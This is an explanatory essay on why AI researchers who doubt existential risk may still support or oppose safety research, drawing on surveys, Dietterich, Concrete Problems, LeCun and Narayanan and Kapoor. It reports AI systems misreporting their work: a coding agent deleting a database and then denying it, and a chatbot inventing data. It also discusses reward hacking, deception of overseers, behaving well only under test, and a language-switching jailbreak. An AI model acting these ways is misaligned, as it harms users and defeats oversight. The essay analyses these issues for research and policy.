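# What AI researchers who doubt existential risk think of safety research

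## What is doubted, and what counts as safety research

An AI researcher can dismiss the idea that advanced AI might wipe out humanity and still want more research on AI safety. Existential risk from AI is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. AI safety research aims mainly to reduce harm from AI systems rather than to make them more capable, and much of that harm is not existential. For example, a driving system can fail to see a pedestrian, and a chatbot can encourage a user's delusion. Public debate tends to conflate AI safety with existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that this can exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways, and may lead people who disbelieve the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures as well.

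Some researchers think existential risk from AI is unreal, negligible, too distant to matter now, or generally overstated. That view leaves open whether safety research matters and whether enough of it will happen without a dedicated effort. A dedicated effort here means research that people fund or do for its own sake, beyond what product development and ordinary scientific careers would produce anyway.

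Three invented researchers show how the answers combine. A roboticist regards extinction by AI as science fiction, but she has seen warehouse arms injure people. She thinks the methods for preventing these injuries are poor and knows of no company that will pay for better ones, so she wants a dedicated effort. Her colleague agrees with her about extinction and the injuries, but he expects manufacturers to solve the problem because warehouses will stop buying machines that injure workers. The same reasoning applied to advanced AI leads to the expectation that it will be safe by default, without a dedicated effort. A theorist believes that human-level machines are centuries away. She takes "safety research" to mean work on controlling such machines, so she sees nothing to study yet, and the question of who should pay for it does not come up.

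The colleague and the theorist would both say that nobody needs to fund a special programme. The colleague thinks the research is valuable but will happen anyway, while the theorist thinks there is nothing for it to study. An interviewer who recorded only that both said no would miss their different reasons.

Belief in existential risk does not determine a researcher's other answers either. A scientist at an AI company might take the danger very seriously and still expect every company to work hard on safety, because losing control of a product would mean losing the product. A researcher may also accept the risk but doubt that anyone can make AI safe. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reserves the term "AI safety skeptic" for such a person.

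### Kinds of doubt

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compiled about 35 objections to the idea of existential risk from AI and sorted them into six categories. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero. Yampolskiy likens doubters to people who deny climate change, and he wants there to be fewer of them. His list is still useful if readers separate the objections from his replies.

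One group of objections concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at or above human level across most intellectual work. Some doubters think AGI is impossible, in which case research on controlling it will never have a use. Others think it is possible but so far away that worrying about it now wastes effort. If they are right, the problem will still arrive one day, so the dispute is about when to start. Yampolskiy answers that safety methods may take even longer to develop than AGI itself. That is a fair point against doubters who rely on distance alone, though it assumes that people can do useful work on machines whose design nobody yet knows.

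A doubter may also expect AGI quite soon but think it will be a controllable tool, meaning software with no goals of its own that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Field contrasts this "tool" outlook with one that pictures future AI as an uncontrollable agent. The two differ mainly on whether a sufficiently capable system would develop drives, such as self-preservation, that nobody programmed into it. A researcher who sees AI as a tool may still worry a great deal about what criminals or governments will do with it. Yampolskiy argues that someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose, and that no argument about the harmlessness of well-made tools covers that case. He treats this objection as close to unanswerable. It does show that malicious AI is possible, but a doubter can accept that and still deny that such an AI would be powerful enough to end or permanently subdue humanity.

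Other researchers think the probability is small but not zero. Of two people who describe the catastrophe as very unlikely, one might put the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other at one in fifty. With about eight billion people alive, the first corresponds to an expected loss of 8,000 lives and the second to 160 million.

For the same reason, someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% is not a doubter in the same sense as someone who puts it at zero, though both can truthfully say they do not expect AI to end humanity. The first is a sceptic only in comparison with people who think catastrophe likely. A 5% risk is one chance in twenty, and no engineer would approve a dam with those odds of failing. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has to judge a precaution against it by how well it works and how much it demands, while someone who puts it at zero has no reason to take even the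 easiest one.

The percentage also refers to more than extinction. The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its main question on existential risk asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who thinks extinction absurd could still give a figure above zero because they think disempowerment is possible. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, warns against taking the answers as forecasts of extinction alone.

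Finally, some researchers accept that the risk is real but rank it below harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination or surveillance. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, calls this deflection, as opposed to denial. The term is unfriendly, since anyone with a limited budget has to rank problems, and a person can rank existential risk low without doubting it. Such a person counts as a doubter only if they rank it low because they believe others have exaggerated it.

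Field's survey measures several of these opinions separately. Field turned the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts into statements for respondents to rate: that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be tools, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". Another statement, that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", is about the research rather than the risk, so a respondent can agree that the risks are overstated but disagree with this criticism of safety work.

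### Narrow and broad safety research

In its narrow sense, "safety research" means work on getting very capable future systems to reliably pursue what people intend, and on keeping them under control if they do not. The first of these is usually called alignment research, a term that also covers work on present systems. In its broad sense, safety research means any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, including robustness (a system keeps working when its input is unfamiliar or hostile), reliability, interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its output), the prevention of misuse, and fairness.

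The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the broad sense the "Safety Conception". Their "Catastrophic Conception", which is close to the narrow sense, confines the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. They found that the same source often switches between the two. Wikipedia's article, for instance, defined AI safety as a field concerned with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Their evidence suggests that people use the term inconsistently, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad sense because the boundaries of a discipline affect who gets money and whom politicians consult.

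Some safety research agendas are much broader than others. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), written for people already concerned about existential risk, openly neglects "non-existential safety and social issues". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes loss of control over AI as one area among several. Its priorities also cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, sexual images of children, the mental health of chatbot users and the reliability of AI agents in business.

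Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh surveyed what safety researchers publish. In November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers, followed up the references of 11 influential works, and kept 383 papers after screening. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the errors and oddities in data that can make models fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour of AI systems and included the handful of papers that directly discuss existential risk. The survey is good evidence that a large body of safety work does not depend on fears of extinction, but weaker evidence about what share of the field that work makes up. One of the search terms was "robust", which favours papers on noisy data. The databases also leave out most of the preprints and online forums where alignment researchers publish much of their work, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

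Safety research in both senses uses many of the same methods. An auditor may use interpretability to learn why a model refused a loan, and an alignment researcher may use it to look for signs that a model is deceiving its overseers. Often you can tell which sense a researcher means only from the problem they are studying.

So someone who supports safety research in the broad sense may not support it in the narrow one. A computer vision specialist might say that society should spend far more on safety research because she is thinking of cars that miss pedestrians in the rain. She could also say, without contradicting herself, that research on aligning superhuman machines deserves no funding. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a similar pattern among critics of the field, using a distinction from political philosophy between a concept, such as justice, and the particular conceptions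 that people form of it. Many critics object to one conception of AI safety, which comes with a definite view of AGI's place in human history, but that objection doesn't necessarily apply to the general concept.

### How the AI Impacts survey defines it

The wording matters most in the AI Impacts survey, because people so often cite its answers as the opinion of the field. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), defined safety research as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. A parenthesis added "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". Respondents then said whether society should prioritize such research more or less than it does now, on a scale from "much less" to "much more".

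The definition excludes safety gained as a by-product of capability work, both by specifying the main aim of the research and in its parenthesis. If a company trains a larger model that invents fewer medical facts, its users are safer, but the aim of the research was a better model, so it falls outside the definition.

The exclusion depends only on what the research is for, not on who pays for it or why. If a bank's lawyers insist on a filter that stops a chatbot from revealing account details, the supplier's research to build one aims mainly to reduce risk. It therefore counts as safety research, even though it was done only for commercial reasons. So a respondent who answers "more" has not said whether companies would do the extra research unprompted.

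Some methods are hard to classify as safety research. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the methods for reducing harm, but it also made chatbots far more useful, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether its main aim was to reduce harm or to make models more useful.

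The definition came with a broad set of examples, including interpretability for the sake of safety, long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and policy research on maximizing the public benefits of AI. The policy example falls outside even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad sense, which excludes work that promotes benefits rather than preventing harm. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add in the journal version (2025) that half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about bias. A respondent who answered "more" could have had any of these in mind.

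Another set of questions in the survey comes much closer to the narrow sense. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI may fully achieve the objective people gave it and still produce a result they did not want. They then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how hard the problem is, and how valuable it is to work on it today compared with other problems in AI. Because the last question is about the value of working on it today, a doubter who thinks AGI is distant can call the problem important but the work premature.

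### The smallest possible overlap

Survey reports usually give each answer separately: one share of respondents doubts the risk, another share wants more safety research. The number who hold both views is what matters here, and the two shares can at least set a minimum for it. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 45 consider existential risk negligible and 80 want more safety research. Only 20 do not want more. Even if all 20 of those are doubters, 25 doubters are left who do want more. The smallest possible overlap is the two shares added together, minus 100%:

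45% + 80% − 100% = 25%

The true overlap could be anything from 25% to 45%. If the two shares add up to less than 100%, as 30% and 60% do, it is possible that no one holds both views.

The arithmetic is exact only when the same people answered both questions. To keep their survey short, Grace and colleagues put many questions to random subsets of respondents, so two published shares may come from partly different people. Because the subsets were random, the sum still gives a fair estimate of the minimum for the whole sample, but a minimum of two or three percentage points could be due to sampling error.

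## The view that AI needs safety research for reasons other than extinction

In March 2015 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that machines trying to exterminate humanity were more science fiction than fact. Dietterich taught at Oregon State University and was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for AI safety to the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. In *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), a news release from the university, Dietterich welcomed the money and called the new attention to AI's risks "long-overdue". He worried that people would hand dangerous jobs to algorithms that do not always work.

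Proponents of this view argue that AI systems already fail, and people already misuse them, in settings where the consequences are serious. The harm grows as the systems become more capable and more people rely on them. The methods that keep other machines safe do not work well enough for machines that learn from data, so someone has to develop better ones, whether or not AI could ever become superintelligent or end humanity.

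Examples of failure are easy to find. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* reports that a coding agent from the software company Replit erased a live database during a test project, then denied it. In *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (2025), a column for the journal Science, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a colleague who asked the chatbot Claude to collect data from a website. Claude returned a neatly formatted table of invented data. Dietterich was already warning about misuse in 2014, including malware that imitates a bank's customers online and bots that spread false news to move share prices.

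The harm a mistake causes depends on what people let a system do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contrasts systems that only make recommendations with systems that directly control something, such as an industrial process. A person can ignore a bad recommendation, but may have no chance to correct a bad action.

The claim about engineering methods matters most, because if existing methods were good enough, companies would need to apply them more carefully, but nobody would need to do new research. Amodei and colleagues note that engineers successfully used an older method, formal verification, on the US federal system that keeps aircraft from colliding, but that this method is often not feasible for modern machine learning. A trained network has no list of human-written rules that people can inspect one by one, as an ordinary program does, and nobody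 can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise concludes that some general software safety engineering applies to AI, but that developers cannot rely on it alone.

Even if this research is needed, manufacturers might do it unprompted to sell a better product. Dietterich gave a reason to doubt that research funders would support it without prompting. In notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said that funding agencies were less interested in safety than in improving the basic capabilities of AI. He thought that grants would draw more academics to the subject. This was one researcher's impression of funders in 2014, and it is weak evidence about companies.

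### Dietterich and robust AI

Dietterich also told GiveWell that he did not rule out a "Singularity", a chain reaction in which machines improve themselves faster and faster, but saw no evidence that one was likely. One reason was that most intelligent systems of the time ran out of memory. CALO, a military-funded digital assistant he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week. He also saw little economic incentive to build AGI. Both points are now dated, and one AI company is named Safe Superintelligence. But his case for safety research does not depend on his being right about the Singularity.

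He wants research on what he calls robust AI. In an interview with Annie Athon Heck for Oregon State's magazine Terra, he defined a robust system as one that behaves as desired even when the assumptions behind it fail, for example because the training data are noisy or an operator makes a mistake. *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018) describes an example of this research, his work on the "open category problem".

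An image classifier sorts objects into a fixed set of categories, so it assigns one of them even to an object that fits none. A self-driving car could therefore mistake an unfamiliar hazard for something harmless. Dietterich's team added an algorithm that scores how unusual each object is. When the score passes a threshold, the car takes a safety action, such as slowing down and pulling off the road.

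Choosing the threshold is the hard part, because nobody can collect labelled examples of everything a car has never encountered. The team instead used an unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of the share that was unfamiliar. Suppose a sample of 10,000 objects contains 200 unfamiliar ones, and 5% of familiar objects score above a given threshold. About 490 of the 9,800 familiar objects will then score above it. If 688 objects in the whole sample do, the remaining 198 must be unfamiliar, so the threshold catches 99% of the 200, and the team can work this out without knowing which objects they are. If the estimate of 200 is too high, the car will have more false alarms, but it will not miss more hazards.

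According to Creighton, this was the first method with a theoretical guarantee for detecting unfamiliar objects. The guarantee holds with high probability, and only if the sample resembles what the car will meet, so a threshold chosen from motorway traffic may fail in a crowded market street.

Dietterich thinks the big risk is that people build the wrong system, and that it is misguided to picture the danger as a machine that turns on its makers. He told Creighton that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "didn't 'go rogue'" but did what its programmers had made it do. He later declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he objects to treating researchers' guesses as a risk analysis. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that useful answers would require funding for research "to carefully assess each risk and benefit".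 That would presumably include the extreme risks.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

A year after Dietterich's statement, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues argued that nobody needs such scenarios to discuss accidents productively, and that the scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

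- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and its objective does not mention vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for an office with no visible mess, so it covers the mess up or switches off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot inspect every action, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback which things are rubbish and which belong to someone.
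- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office and now works on a factory floor, where the same habits may be dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that researchers could run immediately. To study side effects, for instance, a researcher could reward a simulated agent for moving a block through a room full of vases, rearrange the vases on every attempt, and test whether the agent learns to avoid breaking them without being told to.

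*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) does not side with those who doubt existential risk. Amodei and colleagues called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" and expected their research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and presents its five problems as problems for "current and future AI". A researcher could work on any of these problems without deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

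### Two recent versions of the case

Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in the New York Times in 2019 that people should not be scared of superintelligent AI. Her recent work is about how little anyone knows about what current systems can do. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she describes systems that solve very hard problems but fail at easy ones. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, but all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original questions.

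Developers may well fix that weakness, and Mitchell acknowledges that AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But she argues that people cannot predict from a good score on one test where a system will fail next. She reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier ones in training. Another network seemed good at recognising skin cancer, but was relying partly on the rulers that often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions.

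She suggests a remedy from psychology. Researchers who study babies and animals cannot ask their subjects how they reached an answer, so they design control experiments to rule out wrong explanations. For the skin cancer network, researchers might add rulers to photographs of benign lesions. AI researchers have not yet generally adopted such methods.

Mitchell thinks it is misleading to treat AI systems as individual minds. In a 2025 book review, she remarks that it would be strange to say that the Library of Congress "knows" more than any living person. She thinks the choice of metaphor can affect policy. Governments that regard AI as a tool might regulate it like medical devices or cars, while those that fear a "rogue" agent would turn to more aggressive measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training.

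Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is a less clear example of a doubter, because she considers existential risk from AI a legitimate research topic and has worked on it herself. But she rejects treating extinction by a superintelligence as the only or most urgent reason for AI policy. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), she calls for mandatory tests of whether systems withstand deliberate attacks, wherever safety or people's rights are at stake. She also wants a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, independent bodies that audit models and replicate claims about them, and public money for open-source oversight tools. She warns that talk of extinction can make lawmakers wary because it sounds like science fiction.

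### What safety researchers publish

Kasirzadeh bases part of her case on a review she did with Balint Gyevnar. Their searches found 2,783 papers, of which they reviewed 383. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe AI, or that applied only to one narrow use.

The motivation rule probably removed many papers that matched the search term "robust" but had nothing to do with safety. The rule about narrow uses, however, would exclude some relevant work, such as a study of how one type of surgical robot fails, which is the kind of research Dietterich argues for.

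Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was on noise and outliers. The second largest was on lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing inside a model. It was followed by badly specified systems, lack of control over what a system does, unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks, and changes in the environment after training. The smallest group was on undesirable behaviour.

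Few papers discuss existential risk directly, but the fourth-largest group of papers, on lack of control, includes work on AI goals that conflict with human preferences, a central worry of people who fear extinction.

By Kasirzadeh's count, about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete way to reduce a risk. The review also found that researchers often tested an algorithm or proved mathematical guarantees for it, but not both, and that studies of physical robots in the real world were relatively scarce.

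### Where the two agendas coincide

The Future of Life Institute, which fears extreme risks, funded Dietterich's work on unfamiliar objects, although he regards extermination by machines as science fiction. It did so through grants, with money from Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy. The institute says his project on "unknown unknowns" includes detecting unknown side effects of a system's actions, a problem from the 2016 list. Research on extreme risks also uses methods from research on present harms. The Edinburgh Futures Institute credits researchers in "Responsible AI", a field that studies present harms, with developing audits of algorithms and adapting red-teaming from cybersecurity. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

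Reward hacking shows why the same research can be useful to both groups. Suppose an office contains ten messes and a cleaning robot can clear one a minute. Each minute, it loses one point for every mess its camera shows. It loses 55 points (10 + 9 + ... + 1) if it cleans the office, but none if it turns its camera to the wall. A robot that tries only slight variations on mopping never discovers this and appears to work well. A more capable robot tries more strategies and finds the loophole, which exposes a mistake the designer made at the start.

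Someone who sells cleaning robots wants to prevent a robot from scoring well by not seeing dirt, because customers will not pay for dirty offices. Someone who fears extinction worries about the same mistake in a system with far more power. Both can test the same remedies. Amodei and colleagues discuss limiting the total reward, but that does not help here because a robot that sees no dirt already has the best possible score. Combining several measures of cleanliness, such as the camera and complaints from staff, may help, though a single trick could still defeat them all. Another proposal is to train a second system to look for situations that the robot scores highly but people judge to be bad.

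The groups may still disagree about how widely the results will apply. Amodei and colleagues note that developers can often correct reward hacking in simple systems without much loss. If a program that places advertisements goes wrong, the company loses some revenue and replaces the program. They expect the problem to become more severe in systems with more complicated rewards and longer tasks. Those who fear extinction conclude that a remedy that works for a cleaning robot might fail when it matters most. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always progressed in small steps, as when early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures.

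### Where they part

Her reply works less well for deception by a system more capable than its overseers, because a successful deception, unlike an aircraft crash, may leave no evidence to investigate. People can often check the false statements that today's systems make. Mitchell's colleague saw at once that Claude had made up the data, and the missing database contradicted the Replit agent's denial. Researchers can study such cases by comparing a system's answers with a reliable record. If a system could consistently mislead its overseers, they would have no such record and might not know that anything had gone wrong.

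Some methods for present systems would also stop working. Amodei and colleagues suggest "trip wires", weaknesses that developers plant in a system's surroundings to see whether it exploits them. They warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, leave it alone and do harm in less obvious ways. Dietterich's threshold has a similar limitation because it assumes that the sample resembles what the system will meet later. That is reasonable for snow or fallen branches, which do not change when someone studies them, but a system that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only during the test.

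Doubters can reply that no such system exists. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at skills such as long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight. But the same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so there is already something to study.

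Doubters could also use Mitchell's objection to mental vocabulary to reply that "deception" suggests an intention to mislead. But without any such intention, the cleaning robot can learn to hide dirt instead of removing it if training rewards it for what people see. A doubter could accept this and say the supposed deception is just reward hacking, which researchers already study.

That answer works as long as someone can sometimes find the hidden dirt. Suppose the robot gains one point for each mess it hides and loses 100 if an inspector finds it. Inspectors visit one room in fifty. If they find every hidden mess in the rooms they visit, the robot loses an average of two points for each mess it hides, which is more than it gains, so training discourages hiding. If they find only one in four, the average loss falls to half a point, and training encourages hiding. The designer can correct this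 with a larger penalty or more inspections, but neither helps if the inspectors never find anything.

The scalable oversight problem, as described in 2016, was that thorough inspection was possible but expensive. People who fear extinction want research on cases where inspection fails regardless of spending, and they want it early because they doubt that overseers could learn from failures they cannot see. Kasirzadeh's agenda would help with part of this, since it includes tools for examining a model's inner workings. But someone with a limited budget who doubts existential risk has little reason to study undetectable failures first. Dietterich suggested in 2015 that some of the first work should be on defending computers against people who attack them with AI.

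## The view that ordinary development will make AI safe

The roboticist's colleague in the warehouse example expected manufacturers to fix their machines because nobody keeps buying a robot that injures people. Applied to advanced AI, his reasoning depends on four premises:

1. Unsafe AI does not sell.
2. AI improves gradually, so small failures come before large ones.
3. Developers who see a failure correct its cause rather than patch the symptom.
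4. A system must do what its users intend in order to be useful, so work on capability brings control with it.

If all four premises are true, companies have a reason to make AI safe, they get warnings in time, and they learn to control their systems as they improve them. A dedicated safety effort would then add little. Most people who hold a version of this view rely on two or three of the premises.

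The market discourages unsafe AI only when the company that causes harm loses money as a result. That is likely when a customer gets hurt. But if a delivery robot hits a passer-by who isn't a customer, the company may pay only if a court or a regulator makes it. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, which weakens its incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 million, so on financial grounds alone it would spend no more than that to remove the danger.

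Gradual improvement helps only if the small failures resemble the large ones. If developers catch a system moving $50 out of a test account, they have a warning that a later system might empty a pension fund. They get no such warning from a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape detection.

People outside a company can easily miss whether it has fixed the cause of a problem or only a symptom. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a car but comply when someone asks in Welsh. A developer could block such questions in Welsh in an afternoon, while finding out why the model's refusals depend on the language might take months. Customers would see no difference between the two fixes until somebody asked in another language, such as Basque. For ordinary development to make AI safe, then, developers must be able to find the cause and think it worth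 the extra time.

The last premise seems almost true by definition, since a tool that ignores its instructions is a bad tool, but control by the user does not guarantee safety for anyone else. A fraudster also wants a system that does what he intends. The premise also has to hold for work that users cannot check. Otherwise developers could sell a system that only appears to do what people want.

### Yann LeCun and the turbojet

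LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, led AI research at Meta for many years and left at the end of 2025 to found the company AMI Labs. In June 2023, the BBC reported him as saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, how to make one safe. Engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable, and he expected the same to happen with AI. He said people would not build a design that turned out to be unsafe.

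On this view, safety depends on the details of a particular machine. An engineer in 1930 could not have studied how jet engines fail in service, because none existed. Once jets existed, the engineers who made them more powerful also made them more reliable, because airlines needed engines that did not fail. LeCun therefore sees safety as part of designing and repeatedly improving a machine, and considers a separate science of safety unnecessary. In aviation, public bodies also certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and this work is not part of any manufacturer's ordinary development.

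LeCun set out a design in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", and has since called the approach "objective-driven AI". A system of this kind uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of possible actions. Another component assigns each predicted outcome a cost, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest total. Designers build in some of the costs permanently to act as guardrails. For instance, a kitchen robot carrying a knife would predict the outcomes of several routes to the sink and reject one that passes close to a child because of its high cost.

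In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun but fears that AI could cause human extinction, suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He said he would build in submission to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

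Such a guardrail is only as reliable as the prediction it uses. If the robot's model does not classify a child under a blanket as a person, the penalty for passing close by stays low and the robot takes that route. This is a version of Dietterich's problem with unfamiliar objects, and LeCun would presumably expect engineers to solve it as they refine the model.

LeCun's optimism does not extend to the systems that most companies now sell. He has long argued that large language models, which produce text one piece at a time, cannot be made reliably factual or controllable because they do not plan ahead under fixed constraints. He expects developers to abandon them for something better. Anyone who accepts his criticism but expects companies to keep building on language models has less reason to be hopeful than he does.

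### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, base their argument more on how businesses adopt technology. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is a separate species that people might fail to restrain.

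They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. A laboratory may improve a model in months, while a hospital needs years to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Adoption is slowest where errors are most dangerous. Their argument allows for a weaker version of the second premise, in which the power people give AI may grow gradually even if its capabilities jump.

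They also predict that businesses will keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. They take many control methods from other fields, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and the computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs. They suggest that much of people's future work will be supervising AI.

Researchers who hold this view also doubt the old fear that a machine might follow an order so literally that it causes a disaster. They argue that a system has to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gives it real power, and that it will fail in those jobs if it badly misreads its instructions. They take deception more seriously, since a deceptive system could pass those tests, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can study as they build and test systems.

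Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust markets alone to make AI safe. They want regulators to step in where the harm a company causes falls on others, and to require human control where businesses might otherwise give it up. They also want governments to fund research on the risks, collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. Because experts disagree deeply about where AI is going, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help in many possible futures. They call their general aim resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, they would counter AI-assisted hacking by strengthening the defences of the targeted computers, because they think a model that nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as a computer that nobody can misuse.

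Narayanan and Kapoor consider the catastrophic scenarios speculative and have argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, but they have not said that the risk is zero. In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they published a list of shared opinions with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI should not control critical systems, and that very strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ordinary development therefore depends on their forecast that such AGI will not arrive soon.

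### The AI Impacts interviews

In 2019 several researchers at AI Impacts, mostly Robert Long and Asya Bergal, interviewed people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI to record their arguments. According to *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020), they chose prominent researchers inside and outside the AI safety field and at first meant to ask only about reasons for optimism. They spoke to Ernest Davis, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought most of the effort on AI safety should wait. Interviews with five people chosen for their optimism cannot show how common that optimism is, but the transcripts give their reasons at length.

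Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was the clearest doubter among the technical researchers. He had written a critical review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. In *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, Long (2019) reports wanting to know why Davis doubted that these risks were "substantial and tractable enough to merit dedicated work". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, Davis said there was less than a 1% chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within 200 years.

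One of his reasons was that intelligence does not confer unlimited power. For example, Neolithic villagers could have killed a genius from 2019. He also thought it was not especially hard to build an AI that people can switch off and that cannot stop them. He made two exceptions: a system that is too disruptive to switch off, such as one running the power grid, and a system that somebody deliberately built to resist being switched off.

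His version of the fourth premise was that any machine with something like human intelligence would need a great deal of common sense, and so would see no point in committing mass murder to fetch the milk. He argued that its designers would not have to settle the ethical questions that have occupied philosophers for 2,000 years, but only ensure that the machine avoids "spectacularly foolish and evil things". This answers the fear that a machine might misunderstand its orders, but a machine can understand what people want and still have been trained to pursue something else.

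Davis expected AI to do the wrong thing often, through carelessness and incompetent design. He thought engineers should plan for failure, as they do in other fields. He wanted effort to go into the law, the regulation of autonomous weapons, and security, such as preventing an attacker from taking over every car connected to the internet. He thought some research should not happen at all, including work on cheap robots that reproduce themselves, which he compared to the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia. He had not closely followed the work of the safety teams at AI companies and declined to criticise it in detail.

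He also named evidence that would change his mind. Startling progress in machine understanding would shorten his timeline and, he said, make the safety problem harder. In 2019, a program that could read a basic story and answer questions about it would have impressed him. Chatbots now do this routinely, although researchers still dispute how much they understand. He would also reconsider if some types of AI inherently tended to pursue purposes of their own, which he thought wildly unlikely.

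#### Rohin Shah

The most quoted figure from these interviews came from Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he estimated an 80 to 90% chance that things would go well without additional safety work. He then settled on roughly 90%, though he said this felt far too confident.

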